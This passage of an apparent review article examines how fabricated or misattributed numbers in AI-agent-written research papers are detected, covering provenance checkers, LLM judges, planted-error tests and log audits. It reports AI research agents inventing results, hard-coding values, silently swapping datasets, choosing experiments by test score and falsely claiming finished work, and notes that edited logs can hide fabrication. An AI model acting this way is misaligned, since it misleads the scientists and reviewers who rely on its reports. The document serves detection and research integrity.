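Next, the program scores how well the words around the reported number match the words that identify the stored value. If *C* is the set of words around the reported number and *E* is the set that identifies the stored value, the score is

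*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the words that appear in both sets, and |*C* ∪ *E*| counts the distinct words that appear in either set. If several stored values match, the program uses the highest score.

In the photograph example, suppose the words around 79.2 are "new", "method", "test", "accuracy" and "average", and the words identifying the value in the result file are "results", "new", "method", "test", "accuracy" and "mean". The sets share four words and together contain seven different words, so the score is 4/(√7 × √5) = 0.68. "Average" and "mean" don't count as a match because the program compares exact words. Real contexts contain more words, so their scores are usually much lower.

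Finally, the program repeats the scoring with slightly altered values, called decoys. It shifts the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in each direction, which normally gives ten decoys, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

If none of the ten decoys does as well as the reported value, *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09. If one does, *p* = 2/11, or about 0.18. The program certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and *p* is at most 0.1, so the reported value has to beat all ten decoys.

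One paper in the sample reports that an entropy "rises ... to 0.8749 bits". Two stored values match this number. The better match, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", is 0.87487, which differs by 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005. Its context score is 0.38. None of the decoys, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high, so the program certifies the number. The annotators also judged it traceable.

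The best match for the sensor encoder's result of 0.1000 was the configuration setting, which scored 0.11. That is below the threshold, so the program didn't certify the number. This was correct but close, because a score of 0.12 would have been enough.

The method can also certify some misattributed results. Suppose the agent reports 82.7 as the new method's test accuracy, when it is the accuracy on the tuning photographs. The result file might label it with "results", "new", "method", "tuning", "accuracy" and "seed3". With the same five context words as before, the score is 3/(√8 × √5) = 0.47, far above the threshold. The program would certify 82.7 unless a decoy such as 82.5 happened to match a similarly labelled result. It only checks whether the labels have enough in common, so it can't detect that "test" and "tuning" contradict each other.

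### How often the checker is right

Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the thresholds before they labelled any numbers, so they could use all 211 genuine claims to evaluate the program. The table shows the results as they add each part of the program. The last column gives the share of decoys, a separate set of deliberately wrong values, that each rule would accept.

| Rule | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Decoys accepted (%) |
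| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value appears anywhere in the result files | 158 | 50 | 87.4 |
| Same, ignoring bulk data | 158 | 48 | 71.7 |
| Context score added | 95 | 8 | 18.9 |
| Context score and decoy test | 78 | 7 | 1.3 |

Searching for the value alone misses most unsupported numbers. After weighting, this search accepted 87% of them in the part of the sample held out for the final test and 95% in the earlier part. The full checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. In the final test, 27 of the 29 numbers it certified were traceable.

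The decoy test cuts the share of accepted decoys from 18.9% to 1.3%, though it looks unhelpful on the labelled numbers alone, where it blocks 17 traceable numbers and only one unsupported one. The context score mainly catches real results in the wrong place, while the decoy test guards against wrong values that happen to resemble a nearby result. The decoy test's protection matters more if agents invent numbers, because a plausible invention is likely to be close to real results.

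This caution means that the checker certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers, after weighting. Of the 126 labelled numbers it didn't certify, 80 were traceable, so a reader who treated them all as false would be wrong about most of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending the uncertified numbers to a human reviewer.

Another version compared the meaning of the labels instead of their exact words. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, it certified 21 numbers, compared with 57 for the original version. Matching exact words works better here because the labels for a mean and a standard deviation may be nearly identical except for the one word that distinguishes them.

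A language model had the opposite strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 received the annotators' instructions, the context of each number and the three closest matches. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, all of which were misattributed. When the model and the checker both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. Using both would give a small set of well-supported numbers, and the model's judgements would help decide which of the others a person should examine first.

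### Differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on the whole benchmark but obtained figures for only 99 of the 135 papers, mostly because some agents' result files were too large to process. The shares in the table are averages over each agent's papers, and the third column is the count of numbers divided by the count of papers.

| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers per paper | Certified (%) | Value in no result file (%) |
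| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 28 | 75.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 104 | 62.8 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 130 | 17.3 | 6.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 159 | 16.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 140 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

The two OpenAI agents differ greatly from the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this to how traceable the agents' numbers are, not to how easily the checker can read their files. As evidence, they note that the checker certified 50% of the numbers labelled traceable for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the other agents.

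That comparison is weak because the sample was chosen so that certified numbers made up about 40% of it. This brings the two percentages closer together even if the checker works much better on one agent's files.

The benchmark-wide figures suggest that the checker finds a larger share of traceable numbers for some agents than for others. If 92% of GPT-5.6 Sol's certified numbers are traceable, then the checker found at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers, compared with about a third in the labelled sample after weighting. Part of the gap between agents may come from clearer labels in the result files or simpler sentences in the paper. Having fewer numbers can't fully explain the gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 104 per paper.

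Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the judge's integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers, even though nearly all of them occur somewhere in its files. The two scores may differ because the judge applies only two or three traceability criteria to each paper. It may mostly examine the headline results, which Opus 5.5 may report more carefully than the rest.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the agent's uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences with many other numbers, while others were calculations the agent never saved. They treat the idea about headline results as a hypothesis, since testing it would require a labelled sample of this agent's numbers.

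### A second judge passes twice as many papers

To check the benchmark's verdicts, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the official instructions and criteria. Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6. They disagreed on eight papers: Opus 5.5 passed seven of these, and the official judge passed the other one. If the judges were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The judges' verdicts on individual criteria give stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 is more lenient (p = 0.014).

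Some of the difference may come from how the researchers combined repeated gradings. A criterion passed under the official judge only if at least three of four gradings were favourable, whereas Opus 5.5 graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. If a judge is equally likely to pass or fail a borderline criterion, the criterion passes 50% of the time with one grading but only 31% under the three-out-of-four rule.

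A single verdict from Opus 5.5 can also be unreliable. In a separate test on 52 papers, Lee and colleagues had both models grade each paper four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity decision all four times for 86.5% of papers, compared with 69.2% for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria (92.7%, compared with 87.6%), but one changed verdict is enough to reverse the decision on a whole paper.

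Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models, which anyone can download. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the average share of failed integrity criteria fell from 3.5% to 1.3% for OpenAI's agents, from 16.7% to 8.1% for Anthropic's, and from 27.6% to 23.9% for the open-weight models. The larger drop for Anthropic could mean that Opus 5.5 favours models from its own developer, but the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant.

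Nobody checked which judge was right when they disagreed. The benchmark's order of developers therefore looks more dependable than its pass rates.

### Does misattribution outweigh invention?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical integrity failure in this benchmark is misattribution, meaning that the agents did the work but reported some results in the wrong place. The labels support this for many individual numbers. In several of the patterns, the annotators could identify the result that the agent had misused, such as a standard deviation reported as an error.

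The labels separate misattributed from invented numbers less cleanly than the counts suggest. The files contain so many values that 87% of the decoys matched at least one, so an invented number could easily match one too and be labelled "wrong source". If this happened, it was most likely among the matches with unrelated lines, such as the 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say there were only a few of these matches but don't give a count, so the number of inventions among the 47 is uncertain. Conversely, none of the six numbers marked "not found" is necessarily invented.

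The sample also leaves out much of what could be fabricated. Because the program skips whole numbers, the annotators didn't judge claims such as "400 epochs" or "ten seeds". They also didn't label statements without numbers, such as a claim that the agent validated its method. An agent could therefore get every decimal number right in a paper that describes several experiments it never ran. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 papers, half of the benchmark.

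The labels can also fail to reveal selective reporting, since the best of many runs is still traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention InnovationEval, a 2026 study in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all.

A number can be traced to a run even if the experiment was fake. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) examined 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers, using a coding agent to compare each paper with its code and run experiments where necessary. It counts any serious mismatch as a fabrication, including bugs and incorrect formulas. In one paper, the evaluation program added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85, and the paper reported 85.5%. If the program had saved that value as "success_rate", a provenance checker could have certified it.

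Cases like this were common in their sample. They classified 16.8% of claims as experiment fabrication, where the code didn't carry out the described procedure. In 44.6% of those cases, simulated or hard-coded values had replaced part of the experiment. They classified another 3.0% of claims as result fabrication, where the reported number didn't match what the code produced. Of those, 85.9% conflicted with stored logs or files.

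That works out to about 524 claims with simulated or hard-coded values and 177 that conflicted with the stored record. The second figure is somewhat too low because claims with both problems went into the first group. Even so, this sample gives little reason to think misplaced results are the larger problem.

The two studies examined different agents. Many of the papers in *FABSCORE* came from systems built in 2024 and 2025, and the fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% to 53.6% of claims, depending on the source. The agents in Lee and colleagues' benchmark were newer and had no deadline, so they had less need to replace a failed experiment with invented values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept that the balance may differ elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it does.

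### What better labels and inserted values could fix

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents save results under descriptive labels and that a program insert those results into the paper. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw, but they didn't test it.

Descriptive labels would probably make checking easier. In one part of the sample, the checker missed 37 traceable numbers. For 18 of them, it scored another entry, often a log line or a value with a generic label, above the correct result. A more specific label on the correct result could have changed that ranking.

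It's less clear that labels would stop the agent from choosing the wrong number. The standard deviation of 0.0453 was stored with "std" in its label, and the paper still reported it as an error. A program that inserts whichever value the agent selects would have inserted the same number. To prevent this, the program also has to choose the value, for example by always taking the average from the run that the table row describes.

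*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of every value its experiments produced, fills in the tables from that list, and checks the numbers in the text only against results for the same experimental condition. The writing agent can read the list but can't change it. If the check weren't limited to one condition, it would be close to searching for the value anywhere, a method that accepted nearly all the misattributed numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample.

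A system could also save the link between a number and its source when the agent writes the sentence, as data-to-paper does. In the design by Yin and colleagues, the record for each claim can include the field the agent read, the value it took and why the evidence supports the claim. A checker then wouldn't have to guess the source from shared words. It would still have to judge whether the field fits the sentence, because an agent could write "error" and link the number to a field that holds a standard deviation.

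A materials laboratory has tried saving such links in its electronic notebook. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) first examined 26 values that people had entered by hand. Thirteen matched what the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and the software extracted nothing comparable for the other nine. One entry gave a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the software now extracted 8.97 from the file. The notebook couldn't show whether someone had changed the file, updated the software or selected a different measurement.

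Two AI agents did the opposite, naming their source files in the notes but putting no results in the notebook's table of values. The values that the researchers spot-checked were correct. The redesigned notebook saves each value with its source file, software version, and any manual selection or formula. In two later studies recorded by agents, every value stayed linked to its source, and extracting the values again gave the same results. The studies show that agents can maintain such records, but not that the records made the agents more accurate, since the values checked before the redesign were already correct.

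The same approach could prevent some false claims about unfinished work. If a program counts the completed runs and inserts the total, the paper will report nine seeds when only nine finished, even if the plan called for ten. The program has no result to insert for an experiment that never ran, but the agent can still write that the experiment succeeded. Someone has to compare the text with the code to catch a false description of the method, such as the model term that the simulation never used. The benchmark's papers failed that comparison more often than any other.

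## How well do reviewers, judges and log checks detect fabrication?

Most of the audits so far count the problems a checker found. They can't show how many it missed, because nobody knew in advance which papers were faulty. To measure detection, researchers can plant errors or collect confirmed ones, then count how many the checker finds. They also need sound material to count false alarms.

### 115 planted errors

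Liu and colleagues used planted errors to test their Rigor Auditor, an LLM judge that reviews an ARA without running code or consulting outside sources. It lists problems by severity, scores the ARA from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as whether the evidence bears on the claim, and gives an overall grade. They took the ARAs of all 23 PaperBench papers, planted five errors in each, one of each type, and did not show the auditor the list of errors.

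| Planted error | Found (of 23) |
| --- | --- |
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist ("fabricated claim") | 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the exploration history records as a dead end | 23 |
| A claim goes far beyond its evidence | 23 |
| A claim no longer states what would refute it | 21 |
| An experiment points to a claim that doesn't exist ("orphan experiment") | 5 |

The auditor found 95 of the 115 errors, or 83%. It works through the claims one at a time, so it missed most of the orphans, which are experiments that no claim cites.

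Three of the five types are missing fields or broken links, which a script can find without a language model. The other two, dead ends and exaggerated claims, required some judgment. Liu and colleagues suggest moving the search for orphans into their structural check, although their description of that check already includes it.

The scoring was also generous. A finding counted as a hit if it named the right claim or experiment, so a complaint about another feature of that claim could have counted. Because every artifact contained planted errors, the test gives no false-alarm rate.

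The auditor was much better at finding problems than at grading the artifacts. In 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded its average score up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. In 22, it labelled the contradiction with a dead end "critical" but still gave the artifact 3 or 4 on the relevant criterion, where the instructions prescribed 1 or 2. An editor who read only the grades would have accepted most of these artifacts, although each contained five planted errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model should list the problems and a program should calculate the grade from the list.

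### A missing experiment is easier to find than an invented number

Suppose a claim in the photograph study's ARA cites experiment E9, but the experiments file ends at E5. The auditor can find the error by looking for E9, without knowing anything about image recognition or how the agent spent its time.

Now suppose the agent types 81.0 and 81.4 into the result table for E2. The claim cites E2, which exists, and the table contains the five accuracies the plan requires, which average 80.0, as the claim states. Someone would have to find the two crashes in the logs or rerun the experiment to discover the fabrication, and an artifact compiled from a PDF may not contain any logs.

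The auditor's score of 23 out of 23 gives little idea of how often it would catch a fabricated result, because none of the planted errors was an invented value in place of a real one, which is mostly what agents in earlier studies produced. Detection rates can differ greatly between kinds of error. Yu and Wang's checker for sidecars caught every deleted limitation but none of the ten wrong numbers.

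A broken link is also weak evidence of fabrication. None of the 30 ARAs that Liu and colleagues compiled passed the structural check on the first attempt, and broken references made up 42% of the failures. Most missing experiments may be due to clerical errors.

### Testing claims against their own tables

He and colleagues planted 553 faults in the result tables of two papers' ARAs. Each fault made one of the paper's claims false. For example, they swapped the values of the new method and the baseline, or changed one value just enough to reverse a comparison.

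Their testing program found all 553 and raised no false alarms on 19 valid controls. An LLM judge given the same claims and numbers found 342 (62%). A second judge, which could also use a calculator, found 319 (58%). Both judges took nine to ten times as long per check as the program.

The program's perfect score was close to guaranteed, because the researchers kept only faults that reversed a comparison the program tests. The judges' scores are more informative. The judges were given every relevant number and still missed about four faults in ten. Both used the same model, gpt-6-luna, with a limit on answer length, so a stronger model might do better.

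One of the published errors that the program found was in a paper on pruning language models. The paper claimed that its method trained 8.4 times faster than an alternative, but the training times in its own table were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Checking arithmetic suits a program because a reviewer could easily read both the claim and the table without doing the division.

To run such a test, someone first has to turn the claim into an exact comparison. He and colleagues could do this faithfully, and had evidence to test the comparison on, for only 54 of 243 claims. The test also doesn't check whether the table is real, so an agent that invents a table and describes it accurately will pass. The method is therefore better at finding careless reporting than fabrication.

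### Comparing the paper with the code

A paper can also describe an experiment that its code doesn't carry out. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) measured how well language models detect such mismatches. It collected 92 real ones from reproduction reports and from complaints users posted about published code. In one example, the paper describes applying two calculated values directly, but the code first converts both to values between 0 and 1.

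The researchers gave 22 models the papers and code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the real discrepancies. GPT-5 found 70.0% of another 543 that the researchers had planted, but it probably did better on those because it had written them. All the models did worse as the papers and code got longer.

For 20 papers, the researchers checked the models' reported discrepancies by hand and found that 70% to 95% were real, depending on the model. They combined the confirmed discrepancies with those already known, which gave 129. No single model had found more than 56% of the 129, but the models often found different ones, so running several should catch more.

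The models were best at noticing when a step described in the paper was missing from the code. This is encouraging because an agent that reports an ablation it never programmed leaves this kind of gap. The models were worst at noticing when the paper omitted important steps that were in the code. In that case, a reader has to decide which of many unmentioned details matter, without any clue from the paper.

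These figures are for papers by human scientists, and the definition of a mismatch excludes ordinary bugs. An agent's code might be easier to compare with its paper, or the agent might write thousands of extra lines that make the comparison harder. Some newer models may do better. But the best models tested missed more than half of the real mismatches, so a paper that has passed this kind of check could easily still contain one.

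### Detection with and without the logs

Agents can change an experiment in ways that leave no trace in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, for four pitfalls:

- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** the system tests its method on datasets that make it look good.
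- **Data leakage:** it uses the test data while developing the method.
- **Metric misuse:** it reports whichever measure is most flattering.
- **Post-hoc selection bias:** it tries many versions and reports the one with the best test result.

The researchers invented a task that no model could have seen in training, which was to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. To test for leakage, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest leakage.

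Neither AI Scientist-v2 nor Agent Laboratory used the test data for training. But in five of 20 runs, AI Scientist-v2 either replaced the assigned dataset with one it had generated or used only part of the assigned one, and in four of these five it reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory used a generated dataset in one run and a subset in another. Neither of its two papers disclosed this, and the papers by AI Scientist-v2 sometimes omitted such changes too. If a paper presents an accuracy on a generated dataset as a result on the assigned one, that result is fabricated in the same way as the accuracies on random images in the photograph example.

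The impossible scores revealed only the substitutions with the highest accuracy. Agent Laboratory reported 66% accuracy on its generated dataset, below the 70% ceiling, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion.

Both systems also favoured good test results when they chose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. AI Scientist-v2 picked that candidate in 49% of trials, up from none before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%. The finished paper would show only the chosen experiment.

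The researchers then asked an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify each pitfall in 200 projects, half of which contained it. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them in existing projects. They gave the judge either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Pitfall | Found, paper alone (%) | False alarms, paper alone (%) | Found, with logs and code (%) | False alarms, with logs and code (%) |
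| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Metric misuse | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |
| Average | 47.0 | 44.3 | 78.3 | 30.0 |

The judge was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM reviewers that see only the text also accept many invented papers.

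The improvement is large, but the judge was looking for the four pitfalls, not fabricated results. It also received written rules for one pitfall at a time, whereas a reviewer wouldn't know which problem to expect. The judge always received the logs and code together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### How many flagged papers are really fabricated?

Half of the projects in that experiment contained the pitfall. If fabrication is rarer among the papers a journal receives, a larger share of the flagged papers will be false alarms.

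Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and 100 of them contain fabricated results. Its detector catches 80% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 80 fabricated papers and 90 without fabricated results, so only 47% of the flagged papers are fabricated. The other 20 fabricated papers pass.

In general, if *p* is the share of papers that are fabricated, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of flagged papers that are fabricated is

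*pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The next table applies this formula to the hypothetical detector and to the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured. Their rates are for pitfalls, so the last two columns only illustrate what similar rates would mean for fabrication.

| Share of papers with the fault | Flags that are correct, hypothetical detector (%) | Flags that are correct, paper with logs and code (%) | Flags that are correct, paper alone (%) |
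| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 47 | 22 | 11 |
| 50% | 89 | 72 | 51 |

When the journal has only the paper, a flag is almost uninformative, because the share of flags that are correct is barely higher than the share of papers that are faulty. Even with the hypothetical detector, 47% of flags are correct, which is below the standard for a misconduct finding in the United States, where an allegation must be more likely than not true. A flag from that detector is a good reason to ask for the logs, but not to accuse anyone.

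A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the journal puts the 170 flagged papers through another check with the same error rates, it should flag 64 fabricated papers and nine honest ones, so 88% of the remaining flags are correct. The second check would miss 16 fabricated papers that the first one caught. Two language models reading the same text will probably share some mistakes, so rerunning the experiments would be a better second check than having another model read the paper.

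False alarms also add up within a paper. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine numbers, independently of each other, an honest paper with 100 numbers has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A journal that rejected every paper with a flagged number would therefore reject most honest papers of this length.

### What each check needs and costs

Checking the text takes little effort, but invented results can easily pass. The more demanding checks require material that a journal may not have. The table leaves out comparison with hidden reference values, which works only when someone already knows the answer.

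| Check | Needs | Catches | Misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the paper | Text | Contradictions and implausible claims | Plausible invented results | Minutes for a model, hours for a person |
| Checking links with a script | A labelled record, such as an ARA | Claims that cite missing experiments | Invented values with working links | Seconds |
| Testing claims against tables | Result tables and an exact comparison for each claim | Text that contradicts the tables | Invented tables that match the text | Fast to run, but someone has to define the comparisons |
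| Comparing the paper with the code | Text and code | Described steps that the code lacks | Many real mismatches, especially in long projects | A model has to read the whole project |
| Tracing numbers | Text and result files | Many misattributed results and values with no source | Values typed into the result files, and false claims without numbers | Fast to run, but people have to review the uncertified numbers |
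| Auditing the logs and code | Text, code and full logs | Replaced datasets and unreported runs | Anything the logs omit | A model has to read the logs, and people have to investigate false alarms |
| Rerunning the code from scratch | Code, data and suitable hardware | Result files that no program produces | Invented values that a script generates | Hours to days |

Liu and colleagues propose a review process that starts with the checks that take the least effort. A script checks the structure, the Rigor Auditor examines the argument, and an agent then reruns small versions of the main experiments. Human reviewers come last and concentrate on whether the work is new and important. This order saves time, but it leaves the human reviewers relying on automated checks to determine whether the results are real.

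The agent starts with the claims that matter most, such as those that many other claims depend on, and stops when its computing budget runs out. This makes sense for judging a paper's main contribution but less sense for finding fabrication, because the invented experiments in the papers that Miyai and colleagues examined were in secondary analyses, which such an agent would test last or not at all.

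A journal could set aside part of its budget to rerun experiments chosen at random. If a paper reports 20 experiments, two of them invented, and the journal reruns five at random, it has a 45% chance of picking at least one invented experiment. The agent also wouldn't know in advance which experiments it could safely skip running.

### Requiring logs with a submission

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the complete logs and code for any paper by an AI research system. Reviewers usually judge the final manuscript and only sometimes look at the code.

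A rule of this kind would work only if the logs were complete. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had detailed instructions about what to record, yet nearly all submitted inadequate material. A journal would have to decide whether to reject such a paper or send it back.

Submitters can also edit logs. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in existing projects, they changed the logs to match the altered code. Someone hiding a fabricated result could do the same, and a reviewer would find that the log and code agreed. The log would be more trustworthy if software outside the agent's control wrote it during the run and the submitter couldn't change it afterwards. Even then, it would cover only runs in that computing environment, so a submitter could run many experiments elsewhere and record only the best one.
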